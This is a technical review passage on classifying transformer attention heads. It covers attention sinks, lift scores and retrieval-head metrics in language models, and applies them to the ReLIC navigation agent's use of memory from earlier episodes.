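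Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1, so any surplus weight has to go somewhere. They attribute the sink's position to the causal mask, because the first tokens are the only ones that nearly every later token can attend to. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the first part of that explanation by training small models with different kinds of attention. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink, meaning that they gave the first token more than 30% of their weight on average. The figure fell below 1% when the researchers replaced the softmax with sigmoids that did not have to sum to 1, and rose to 30% when they made the sigmoids sum to 1. This is good evidence that the fixed total is a major cause of sinks.

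Gu and colleagues also gave each head a learned key with a value of zero, the same design as in the main ReLIC agent. The sink moved from the first token to the learned key. 73% of heads now had a sink at the learned key and none had one at the first token, while the model predicted text about as well as before. The zero mattered because a sink works best if reading it has no effect. When they fixed the value at a large non-zero vector instead, most of the sinks at the learned key disappeared and many reappeared at the first token.

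Ordinary models approximate attending to nothing by shrinking the first token's value vector. Fu and colleagues found that this vector is close to zero in several models, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance. This can mislead a classification based on attention weights. A head that always puts 95% of its weight on the first token looks episode-invariant on an attention map, but if that token's value is near zero, the head is in effect a zero-attention head. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying sinks by high attention weight combined with a small value vector, which would distinguish zero-attention heads from episode-invariant ones.

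Models develop this arrangement in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes GPT-2's sink to three interacting components: a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of the position encoding, and structure in the matrix that produces keys. Disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves the sink, but other models have sinks without one or another of these components. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a few large heads form stronger sinks than many small heads with the same total size, apparently because keys with more dimensions make it easier to separate the sink's key from the others.

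### Whether sink heads are idle

Fu and colleagues measured how active each head was by averaging $1-a_0$ over many tokens. In Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen models, a few heads were consistently active and many others were barely active. Fu and colleagues also cite two studies in which researchers disabled more than a quarter of a model's heads without reducing its accuracy. However, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the first token can badly damage a model, even though sink heads cluster in redundant parts of the network.

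These findings are compatible because disabling a head removes its output, while removing its sink enlarges that output. A head with 95.7% of its weight on a zero-value sink has an output only 4.3% as large as it would be without the sink, so disabling the head changes little. Deleting the sink's token makes the softmax distribute all of the weight among the remaining tokens, and the output becomes 23 times as large. If this happens in hundreds of heads at once, the later layers receive much larger outputs than they normally do, which would explain the perplexity of 5,158.

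However, *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that masking the main sinks causes only minor losses in models that refine a whole text over several passes. Sinks in those models move, appear and vanish between passes.

Low average activity is weak evidence that a head is useless, because a head could be off for 99 tokens out of 100 and supply something essential at the other one. Fu and colleagues, however, provide some evidence of wasted capacity. When they added a training penalty for using heads unevenly, the average benchmark score of their largest ordinary model, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 45.5 to 46.8. This small gain suggests that the idle heads could have done more, but that their idleness was not hurting performance much.

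### Released models with a built-in sink

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every attention head, which allows a head to attend to no token. In effect, the bias replaces the 1 in Miller's denominator with $e^{b}$, where $b$ is a learned number for each head. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has 2,304 of these numbers. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model discards the weight on this extra term, the sink, before it multiplies the weights by the values, and does not rescale the rest. The weights on the tokens therefore sum to 1 minus the sink's weight.

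Half of the layers in gpt-oss have an attention window of 128 tokens, and the others can attend to as many as 131,072, so the same sink score has very different effects in the two. If all the tokens had a score of 0, a sink score of 10 would absorb 99% of the weight in a full window of 128 tokens, but only 14% in a full context of 131,072. The windows also make attention maps harder to interpret, because a blank area may only show which tokens are outside the window. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that a head in a windowed layer has zero weight on the first token as soon as that token leaves the window, whatever the head has learned.

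A model with a built-in sink may still use the first token as a sink. Fu and colleagues report that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, another model with a learned sink, but they see no first-token sink in their attention maps for gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found sink-like attention to the first token in gpt-oss-20b, which rose and fell from layer to layer. The paper hypothesizes that the model still needs the first token as a source of constant output, because its built-in sink has no value vector to produce that output.

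Qwen3-Next uses gated attention instead. It applies an ordinary softmax, then multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from each token's vector. A head can therefore spread all of its attention over the input and still contribute almost nothing, so its attention map would not show that it was off. To find the model's zero-attention heads, a researcher would have to record the gates as well as the attention weights.

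## Scores that assign a head to a type

Elawady and colleagues sorted heads by looking at pictures of their attention. A researcher can instead score each head by adding up its attention weights in each part of the context.

### Attention share by region

Write $a_{tu}$ for the weight that a head gives to step $u$ when it reads from step $t$, $a_{t0}$ for the weight on the sink, and $E_t$, as before, for the episode of step $t$. The weights at step $t$ divide into three shares:

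$$A_{\text{current}}(t) = \sum_{u \le t,\; E_u = E_t} a_{tu}, \qquad A_{\text{earlier}}(t) = \sum_{E_u < E_t} a_{tu}, \qquad A_{\text{sink}}(t) = a_{t0}.$$

Each head's three shares sum to 1. Averaging each share over many reading positions gives three numbers per head, which replace the 3 million entries of its attention map. The average should leave out the first episode because no episodes come before it.

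An average can hide rare but important events. Suppose a head puts all its attention on a sighting of the target from an earlier episode at 25 of 2,455 steps, and attends only within the current episode at the others. Its attention to earlier episodes then averages about 1%, which looks like noise. Counting the steps at which more than half its attention goes to earlier episodes would reveal the 25 lookups.

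The raw share also depends on how much of the context each region takes up. If the current episode has 55 of the 2,455 steps, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole context gives 97.8% of it to earlier episodes. This head would be classified as "inter-episode" under a rule that requires more than half of the weight to fall on earlier episodes, even though it has no preference for them.

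### Lift

Lift corrects for the size of a region. It divides the region's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

$$L_R(t) = \frac{A_R(t)}{n_R(t)/n(t)},$$

where $n_R(t)$ is the number of tokens in region $R$ that the head can attend to from step $t$, and $n(t)$ is the number it can attend to altogether. A lift of 1 means no preference. The following numbers are an invented illustration for a head that puts nothing on the sink:

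| | Current episode | Earlier episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 55 | 2,400 |
| Share of the steps | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| Share of the attention | 30% | 70% |
| Lift | 13.4 | 0.72 |

By raw share this is an inter-episode head, but by lift it strongly favours the current episode, where a step gets about 19 times as much weight as an old one. Both descriptions are correct. Lift shows which steps the head has learned to weight more heavily, but if the value vectors are of similar size, most of the head's output comes from earlier episodes, so it may carry old information.

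Lift has a maximum, because a region can't receive more than all of the attention. In this example, the lift towards the current episode can reach 44.6, while the lift towards earlier episodes can't exceed 1.02. A head that attends only to earlier episodes would score 1.02, which is hard to distinguish from the score of 1 for a head with no preference. In a long trial, a threshold of 2 or 3 would find intra-episode heads but never inter-episode ones. It is better to compute a separate lift for each earlier episode, which can reach 19 for an episode of 129 steps, or to compare the weight per step in the two regions directly.

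The start of an episode causes the opposite problem. After 2,400 old steps, the first step of a new episode is the only token in its region, and a head that gives it 30% of the weight has a lift of 720. A few such steps can dominate an average. To avoid this, the attention shares and the token shares can each be summed over all steps before the first sum is divided by the second.

The sink needs separate treatment too. A head with 90% of its weight on the sink, 3% on the current episode and 7% on earlier ones has a lift of only 1.3 towards the current episode, although it divides the rest of its weight exactly as the head in the table does. Dividing the shares by the weight that is not on the sink brings the lift back to 13.4. One would then also report the sink's share, because the preference applies to only a tenth of this head's attention.

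*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) calls the same ratio the "sieve bias score" and applies it to the 144 heads of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The paper defines a region for each of four roles: nearby tokens, grammatically related tokens, tokens in the same sentence, and the special tokens that mark where sentences begin and end. Its "block heads", which favour tokens in their own sentence, are a close analogue of intra-episode heads.

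Pande and colleagues also addressed the problem of averages by computing the lift on 1,000 inputs per task and giving a head a role only if a statistical test showed that its mean was above 3. In one example, a head's average lift reached 3, but it failed the test because its scores were widely spread and skewed. They tested each role independently, so a head could have several. On average 73% of heads favoured the special tokens, 71% of the grammatical heads were also local heads, and only 9% of heads had no role. A comparable test on an agent's heads would need many trials, whereas the ReLIC maps come from a single trial.

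Pande and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 partly by judgement, rounding up from the mean of all their scores, which was about 2.8. In a text of two sentences, a head that attends only within sentences has an average lift of exactly 2 over all tokens, whatever the sentence lengths. That is below the threshold, yet they report block heads in all three tasks with two-sentence inputs, so some detail of the counting, perhaps padding tokens, must have raised the scores.

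### A test for episode invariance

Share and lift can't identify an episode-invariant head, because they describe attention under one division into episodes. The test below is a proposal, not a published procedure. It changes the division and measures how much of the attention stays on the same tokens. If $a_u$ is the weight on token $u$ before the change and $a'_u$ the weight on the same token afterwards, their overlap is

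$$O = \sum_u \min(a_u, a'_u),$$

with the sink included in the sum. The overlap is 1 if nothing moved and 0 if the head attends to entirely different tokens.

One version of the test moves an episode boundary. Suppose the current episode has 100 steps, and the researcher raises the episode index of the last 40 by one without changing the images, their order or the step numbers. Before the change, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the steps indexed as the current episode gave each of the 100 steps 0.01. Afterwards, it gives each of the last 40 steps 0.025, so the overlap between the old and new weights is $40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$. Another version reorders the earlier episodes and leaves the current one in place. Elawady and colleagues shuffled old episodes during training, so their agent should cope with this change.

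The two versions separate heads that look alike on an attention map. For a reading position at the end of the 100-step episode, one would expect:

| What the head attends to | Overlap after moving the boundary | Overlap after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| The current episode, evenly | 0.4 | 1 |
| The previous step | 1 | 1 |
| Whatever token comes first in the context | 1 | 0 |
| An old sighting of the target | about 1 | about 1 |

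The phrase "the same tokens" is ambiguous in the third row. A head that always attends to the first position ignores the boundaries, but after reordering, that position holds a different token. The last row shows that a high overlap doesn't establish that a head attends to certain tokens regardless of the task, since a head that searches for the target will also follow it when it moves. Changing the target while keeping the context fixed would separate the two.

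Moving a boundary changes what the first layer's heads write into each token, so a head in a later layer may shift its attention without itself responding to the boundary. To rule this out, the researcher can compute the later head's queries and keys from the original token vectors and change only the rotation that encodes the episode index. Raising *every* index by one checks the code, because rotary scores depend only on differences between indices and the overlap should stay at 1.

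Researchers have run parts of this test on language models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, inserted the same sentence at ten different depths in a long text, which tests whether a head follows content or position. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, replaced the question with "N/A" and subtracted the attention each passage still received. They did this to rank passages, but the subtraction would also show how much of a head's attention is independent of the task.

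### Previous-token, first-token and local-window scores

Language-model researchers have long used simpler scores for heads whose attention depends mainly on position. Pande and colleagues describe earlier methods that differed widely. One group trained an image classifier to recognise patterns in attention maps. Another called a head local if its highest attention weight fell on a neighbouring token in at least 90% of cases.

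*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) sorts all 192 heads of a small 24-layer language model with 114 million parameters. The researchers ran the model on 50 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories and averaged four raw attention shares for each head. The previous-token score is the share of attention on the token just before the reading position, the first-token score is the share on the marker that begins the text, and the local-window score is the share within five tokens. The induction score is the share on tokens that followed an earlier match for the current text.

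The best previous-token heads scored 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95, but the best induction head scored 0.25. A single cut-off for all four scores would therefore either miss every induction head or include heads with weak positional preferences. The categories also overlap by definition, since a head with 0.97 of its weight on the previous token has at least that much in the local window.

Short passages inflate the local-window score. If the window is the current token and the four before it, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.27 on average over a 64-token passage, because the window covers all the available context at the first five positions and much of it for some time after. Over a context of 2,455 steps, the same head would score 0.014. A score of 0.27 therefore shows a strong preference for nearby tokens in the longer context but no preference in the short passage, so the score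 should be converted to lift before comparing contexts of different lengths.

For an agent, the first-token and previous-token scores would help to find the sink heads and previous-step heads that an attention map can mislabel.

### Retrieval heads and streaming heads

The scores for retrieval heads use a different kind of region, the tokens that contain the information the model needs. The standard test is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher inserts a sentence with an unusual fact (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for the fact.

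Wu and colleagues gave a head credit for a needle token if two things happened at once: the model produced that token in its answer, and the head's highest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense, the retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9 on that test. Its final score is the average over all the tests, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the definition. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In the models they studied, 3% to 6% of heads did so, and 45% to 73% scored exactly 0.

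The score depends only on which token has the highest weight. A head with 60% of its weight on an attention sink at the first token and 40% on the correct needle token gets no credit, while a head with 3% on the correct token and slightly less on every other token gets full credit. The score also requires copying, so it excludes heads that find a relevant passage the model then paraphrases.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the second problem with a query-focused score, which drops the copying requirement. It uses prompts that contain several documents followed by a question, and needs to know which documents are relevant. For a question $q$ and relevant documents $D^*$, a head scores

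$$\frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{u \in D^*} a_{tu}.$$

This score is the attention share defined above, with the relevant documents as the region and the words of the question as the reading positions. It doesn't correct for the size of the region, but that doesn't matter when ranking heads on the same examples, because the region is the same size for every head.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two scores' top-32 lists share only eight heads. Zhang and colleagues found their heads with 70 questions about long chat histories, not with needle tests. Even so, disabling their top 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the copying score's top 32 did much less damage. This is good evidence that the copying score misses heads the model needs, even for copying.

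*DuoAttention* (2024) distinguishes retrieval heads from streaming heads. Bayram (2026) describes the distinction in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*: most heads are streaming heads, which attend locally, and a model can save memory by keeping the full context only for its retrieval heads.

The split between retrieval and streaming heads is different from the split between intra-episode and inter-episode heads. A head that finds the last bowl the robot passed is a retrieval head whichever episode the bowl was in. If the robot passed the bowl 40 steps ago, the head may be attending within the current episode, and if the robot passed it in episode 2, the head is attending to an earlier one. A streaming head with a window of five steps would nearly always stay in the current episode, but one with a window of 1,000 steps would span about eight episodes.

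### Thresholds, prompts and the choice of score

The choice of threshold can change the number of retrieval heads several-fold. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, counted every head with a retrieval score of at least 0.01. They attribute that cut-off to Wu and colleagues, whose paper uses 0.1. At 0.01, 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B (26%) qualified in at least one of five languages. Using a cut-off of 0.1, Bayram found 59 (7.5%) in a model of the same family and size. The two studies also differ in the number of languages and the exact score, among other things, so the threshold doesn't account for the whole gap.

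The classification also depends on the prompts. Patel and colleagues translated the needles into English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans, inserted each into Wikipedia text in that language, and repeated the 600 tests. Of the heads that qualified in at least one language, 58% qualified in all five in Qwen2.5-7B, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 42% in Phi-3.5. In Phi-3.5, about a fifth qualified only in English. The equivalent for a navigation agent would be to repeat the classification with different houses and targets, since a head that is inter-episode when the target is a bowl might not be when the target is an apple.

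In longer contexts, a head can fall below a threshold on raw share of attention even if it still locates the right place. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to trace a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct connection among the 5% that received the most attention, but the total weight on it dropped sharply. Share tracks the model's performance better, while rank is better evidence of what a head selects for.

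Bayram checks the choice of score in the most detail, as part of a study of whether rotary position encoding interferes with retrieval heads. The study used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, placed in texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. A head's score was the proportion of tests in which its highest attention weight fell on the needle at the position where the answer begins.

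| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

A larger base makes the slow pairs in the encoding turn more slowly, and one hypothesis was that this would prevent retrieval heads from forming. The counts don't show this effect, but the models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base. The counts also vary with the texts. OLMo-2 had between 81 and 95 retrieval heads, depending on the set of context lengths.

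Bayram then identified the heads again with a stricter score, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The two lists, cut to the same length, shared 47% of their combined heads in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5. Which heads count as retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 therefore depends heavily on the score.

The heads on both lists can still affect the model's accuracy. Disabling the 87 heads in OLMo-2 reduced its needle accuracy from 1.00 to 0, while disabling 87 random others had no effect. In Qwen2.5, disabling 58 heads reduced accuracy to 0.58. Accuracy may have stayed above 0 there because the score missed some of the heads that retrieve.

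In the study's main experiment, Bayram followed earlier work by Chiang and Yogatama and set the slowest-turning dimensions of the rotary encoding to zero in the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2. Accuracy was 0.885 with 16 of the 128 dimensions removed and 0.175 with 32 removed. Removing 32 random dimensions left accuracy at 0.98. These results agree with the earlier arithmetic for the slow pairs, and the same experiment could show whether ReLIC's inter-episode heads rely on those pairs.

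The Mistral-7B results show that a poor choice of heads can produce a false negative. Removing the slow dimensions from the top 30 heads lowered accuracy by only 0.005, but removing them from all 97 detected heads lowered it by 0.69. When Bayram chose half of the heads by the stricter score, accuracy fell to 0, and the same change in other heads did no harm. A researcher who stopped at 30 heads would have concluded that Mistral doesn't use these dimensions for retrieval. The study has a single author and no independent replication, and the Mistral results come from one random seed. Still, the same problem could affect any attempt to disable an agent's "inter-episode heads", because heads missing from the list may hide the effect.

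### Heads that retrieve for one token and not the next

Most of these scores summarise a head over a whole set of tests, so a head that always does a little retrieval can score the same as one that does all its retrieval at certain moments. Wu and colleagues separated the two by also counting how often a head copied at least one needle token. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads did so in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. Weaker heads responded only to particular words or contexts. When the model made up an answer instead of finding the needle, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, which usually serves as a sink. A score based only on the weights at that moment would classify these heads as zero-attention heads.

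Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored every head afresh for each generated token. A head scores 1 for a token if it meets the copying criterion at that step and 0 otherwise. The needle was a long random string, which the model could not have memorised. Five models gave these results:

| Model | Active heads per token | Heads active at least once | Overlap between neighbouring tokens |
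|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |

The overlap in the last column is the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 13 heads with a similarity of 0.28 share about six, so more than half of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B change from one token to the next.

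Something in the model's state evidently determines which heads will retrieve at each step. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's last hidden layer at the same step. Its F1 score, which balances missed heads against false alarms, was between 0.80 and 0.86.

How far this undermines fixed labels depends on where the active heads come from. Lin and colleagues compared them with a fixed list of the heads that score highest on average. The similarity fell as they extended the list, from 0.35 for the top 20 to 0.12 for the top 100 in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the active heads don't simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed pool. But by this measure, the similarity between a set of 13 heads and a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, even if the list contains all 13. The reported 0.1236 implies that at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads were in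 the top 100, on average. The same calculation for the other four models puts between 89% and 99% of the active heads there.

The numbers therefore fit a pool of about 100 retrieval heads, with the model using a different handful for each token. A fixed label can identify the heads in the pool but not which of them are retrieving for a given token.

Lin and colleagues also disabled heads token by token. They ran the model normally for one step, noted which heads were retrieving, disabled those and generated the token again. This damaged performance far more than disabling the same average number of top-ranked fixed heads or random heads. In a 5,000-token text, accuracy fell from 1 to 0 by the time they had disabled 20 active heads, although other heads from the fixed list became active in their place. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because some of the fixed heads would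 have been idle at that step, and disabling an idle head has little effect. But it does show that a head's average score is a poor guide to its importance at any one step.

For questions that need several facts, Lin and colleagues dropped the copying criterion and measured the share of attention on the relevant facts, excluding sinks and the most recent tokens from the total. The active heads again changed from token to token. They then used five heads to select which parts of the context the model could read. In Llama-3.1-8B, reselecting the heads at each retrieval gave 45.6% exact answers, against 39.8% with five fixed heads. With ten or twenty heads, the difference was about one percentage point. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, with 42.8% against 38.4%.

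A navigation agent may switch in the same way. For example, it may attend to an old sighting when a new target appears and to the current episode while it steers around a table. Computing the three shares at every step, not just their averages, would show whether it does.

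## What heads recall from earlier episodes, and whether the agent needs it

A head might switch when the agent gets a new target. Elawady and colleagues tested this by keeping the agent's history fixed, changing only the object it had to find, and checking which past steps a head attended to.

### Swapping the target

The test uses a history of 2,455 steps from 19 episodes in an unseen house. The procedure is:

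1. Load the whole history into the context.
2. Add one new observation, the first step of a 20th episode, which names a target such as a bowl.
3. Record how much weight a head gives to each of the old steps when it reads from the new one.
4. Replace the new observation with one that names a different target, and repeat for all 20 object types.

This is a clean comparison, because the new token can't alter the old keys and values, and all 20 runs share exactly the same memory. If $q_g$ is the head's query when the target is $g$, the weights on two old steps $u$ and $v$ have the ratio

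$$\frac{a_u}{a_v} = \exp\left(\frac{q_g \cdot (k_u - k_v)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the queries and keys already include the rotation for the episode index. Only $q_g$ differs between runs. If the head moves from one old step to another, the new target must have changed its query.

The new observation starts an episode, so every old step belongs to an earlier one. A strict intra-episode head could attend only to the new token and the sink.

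Elawady and colleagues show the results for two heads on floor plans. Lines connect the agent to the places where it stood at the attended steps, and more opaque lines mean more weight. The first is an inter-episode head, which they say recalled several instances of the target from the history. The plans for the second cover all 20 object types and include the two images with the highest weight. They label the second head the "object detection head" in a caption but don't explain the name in the text, so it may be the same head as the first.

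The image encoder probably does most of the object detection. The original encoder was poor at spotting small objects, so Elawady and colleagues first trained it on about 21,000 images to identify which of the 20 object types were in view, and then froze it. An old token therefore probably contains something close to a list of visible objects, and the head only has to match the target in its query with that list.

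The test shows that the head's attention depends on the goal. A head that always attended to the start of the trial or to the latest episode would have attended to the same steps in all 20 runs.

It is less clear what the head matches. Every old token also carries the target of its own episode, and successful episodes end with that target in view, so a head that matched only target names would often attend to good images of the right object. Correct sightings of objects that had never been targets would show that the head matches what the agent saw. If all 20 types were equally likely, about seven or eight would not have been targets in 19 episodes, but Elawady and colleagues don't say which ones.

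The evidence also consists of pictures of selected heads in a single trial. A head's attention could be measured, because the simulator can determine which objects were in view at every step. A 20 × 20 table could show, for each target, the share of attention that goes to sightings of each object. High values on the diagonal, after correcting for how often each object was in view, would confirm that the head finds the current target.

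The test doesn't show that the agent's action depends on the attention. Elawady and colleagues introduce it as part of a comparison between successful and failed episodes, but they report no outcome for any of the 20 targets. Later layers could leave unused what the head retrieves. PPO also trains the network to predict future reward, and having seen a bowl earlier makes success more likely even if the agent doesn't know how to get back to it. The head could therefore improve this prediction without affecting the agent's next move.

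### Success over a trial

Behaviour gives firmer evidence that the agent uses its history. Elawady and colleagues measured the success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length), which Gupta and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i^*}{\max(L_i, L_i^*)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L_i$ is the length of the agent's path and $L_i^*$ is the length of the shortest possible path. An agent that walks 20 metres to an object 5 metres away scores 0.25, and one that never finds it scores 0.

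The comparison covered about 8,000 steps in each unseen house. Each agent had trained for 500 million steps, with three random seeds per method.

| Agent | What carries over between episodes | Success in first episode | Success later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIC | the full record, through attention | 23% | 43% after 15 episodes |
| ReLIC with attention between episodes masked | nothing | about 20% | no improvement |
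| Single-episode transformer | nothing | about 20% | 22% |
| Transformer-XL | a memory of fixed size | about 10% | no improvement |
| RL² | a recurrent hidden state | about 10% | lower than at the start |

ReLIC's SPL rose from 0.07 to 0.188, while the other agents stayed between 0.025 and 0.075. Part of the rise came from finding objects more often, which alone would have brought SPL to about 0.13. The rest came from taking more direct routes. The average efficiency of successful episodes, which is SPL divided by the success rate, rose from about 0.30 to 0.44.

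The masked version is the most useful comparison because it keeps ReLIC's architecture and training procedure. Its mask applies to every head in every layer, so no information can pass between episodes, even indirectly through other heads.

The masked agent doesn't improve, so ReLIC's gain can't come from later episodes being easier. Curves by episode number can mislead because trials with quick successes fit more episodes into a fixed number of steps, so the last points may come mainly from easy houses. This doesn't affect the figure for 15 episodes, because even 15 failures in a row use only 7,500 steps.

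We can't tell from the masked agent which heads matter, because the mask blocked all 32 from accessing earlier episodes at once. The heads also trained under the mask from the beginning, so they may have developed quite differently from ReLIC's.

The finished ReLIC agent's architecture largely determines how the same mask would affect it. The step count and odometry restart in each new episode, and the rotary encoding depends only on differences between episode indices. Without access to earlier episodes, the agent would compute almost the same thing as in a first episode (the index might still affect the sink's score), so it should succeed about 23% of the time. The 20-point rise over a trial therefore already measures how much the trained agent gains from attending to earlier episodes, summed over all its heads.

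### The missing experiment

A researcher could estimate how much of that gain comes from each type by disabling the heads of one type at a time in the trained agent. Elawady and colleagues did not do this, but such an experiment could draw on methods from work on language models.

The simplest intervention replaces a head's output with zeros. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also tries replacing it with the output of another, randomly chosen head. Zeros suit ReLIC because any head with all its weight on the sink already outputs zeros, and the later layers are trained to work with them. However, zeroing a head removes everything it does, including anything it does within the current episode.

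A narrower intervention blocks the head's access to one region. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) does this for an empty "thinking" block that precedes a language model's response. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model gave it at least 10%. The researchers removed attention to the block in the 5% or 1% of heads that attended to it most and, for comparison, in an equal share of randomly chosen heads.

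In the navigation agent, the blocked region would be all earlier episodes. Blocking it can't affect the first episode of a trial, so a lower success rate in the 15th would reflect lost memory rather than general damage. The random heads should come from the same layers as the heads under test, because each layer has only eight heads and disabling five of them might do harm whatever their type.

If the inter-episode heads carry the memory, one would expect roughly the following. Only the first row contains measurements.

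| Change to the trained agent | First episode | After 15 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 43% |
| Block earlier episodes in the inter-episode heads | 23% | close to 23% |
| Block earlier episodes in as many other heads | 23% | close to 43% |
| Disable the intra-episode heads completely | lower | lower |
| Disable heads that have zero attention throughout | 23% | 43% |

A small drop in the second row would be hard to interpret because other heads might take over, as Lin and colleagues saw in language models, or the classification might have missed some of the heads that matter. A finer test masks a single memory, such as the only sighting of a bowl. That test belongs with the question of what memory tokens contain.

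The closest published result is for language-model agents that receive records of past trajectories in their prompts. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) reports that masking the heads with the highest retrieval scores, ten in Qwen-2.5-7B and five in Llama-3.1-8B, removed much of the benefit of the records. Masking the same number of random heads had little effect. This makes a similar result in ReLIC more plausible. But heads may be less specialised in a navigation agent that has 32 of them, and the retrieval score doesn't distinguish the current attempt from earlier attempts.

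### Finding objects that were never targets

ReLIC could also improve through a less interesting kind of memory, in which the agent learns routes only to objects it has already had to find. When Elawady and colleagues gave it the same target for 19 episodes in a row, it improved on every object type. It adapted well to bowls, apples and cracker boxes, but strawberries and tuna cans remained difficult. Remembering old routes could explain all of these results.

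A second analysis, which groups object types by the episode in which they first became the target, counts against that explanation. The agent did better on types that first came up late in the trial, after many episodes with other targets. Elawady and colleagues conclude that after 19 episodes the agent can "reliably" find any type of object in the house. That is too strong, since even their best agent, trained for a billion steps, succeeded only a little over 55% of the time after 80 episodes. But the improvement clearly extends to new targets.

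The agent may have noticed these objects in passing, or it may have learned the layout of the house and so searched more efficiently. The goal-swap test favours the first explanation because the head attended to sightings. To separate the two, one could compare new targets that had appeared in an earlier image with new targets that had not. Remembering sightings would help only with targets that had appeared, while knowing the layout would help with both kinds.

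The agent also benefits from an expert's experience. Elawady and colleagues filled ReLIC's context with the recorded paths of an expert that took the shortest route to random objects. ReLIC wasn't trained on such paths, but with 16 of them in its context, it succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than with 16 episodes of its own exploration. The agent's weights and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the contents of the context. The advantage probably comes from the expert's observations, since its paths lead directly to objects and cover more of the house.

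### When the agent starts to use its memory

ReLIC acquires this ability late in training. Elawady and colleagues tested versions saved at different points in training. Those saved at 52 million and 157 million steps did no better at the end of a trial than at the start. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, success in the first episode rose by 2 points, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10. During that period, the agent mostly got better at using its history rather than at searching an unfamiliar house.

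The early versions had no mask, so their heads could attend to earlier episodes. Access to those episodes is therefore necessary for improvement over a trial but not sufficient. Classifying the heads in each saved version would show when inter-episode heads first appear. If they already exist at 52 million steps, when the agent gains nothing from its history, then the attention pattern alone is a poor sign of working memory.

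An agent that can memorise its training houses has no reason to learn to use its context. Elawady and colleagues found that in-context learning needed a dataset too varied to memorise, so they arranged the objects in each house in several ways. Gupta and colleagues report that this dataset has 333 arrangements, and they created 11,100 for their own agents.

How often the agent updates its weights also affects how much it improves over a trial. Standard PPO would collect a full context of 4,096 steps before each round of learning. ReLIC instead updates every 256 steps as the context fills. In the smaller ReplicaCAD homes, an agent improved by 25 points over a trial with these partial updates, but by only 5 points without them.

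### Recall by content or by recency

Elawady and colleagues say they shuffle old episodes during training because an episode should be equally informative wherever it occurs in the trial, and because the varied order keeps the agent from overfitting. Without shuffling, the final success rate was 3 points lower and the agent took less efficient routes, though they ran this comparison only in ReplicaCAD.

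A rule such as "attend to images of the target" works in any order, unlike "attend to the episode before last", so training on shuffled episodes favours recall by content. (Some recency information survives, since episodes that began after the last shuffle are still in their true order.)

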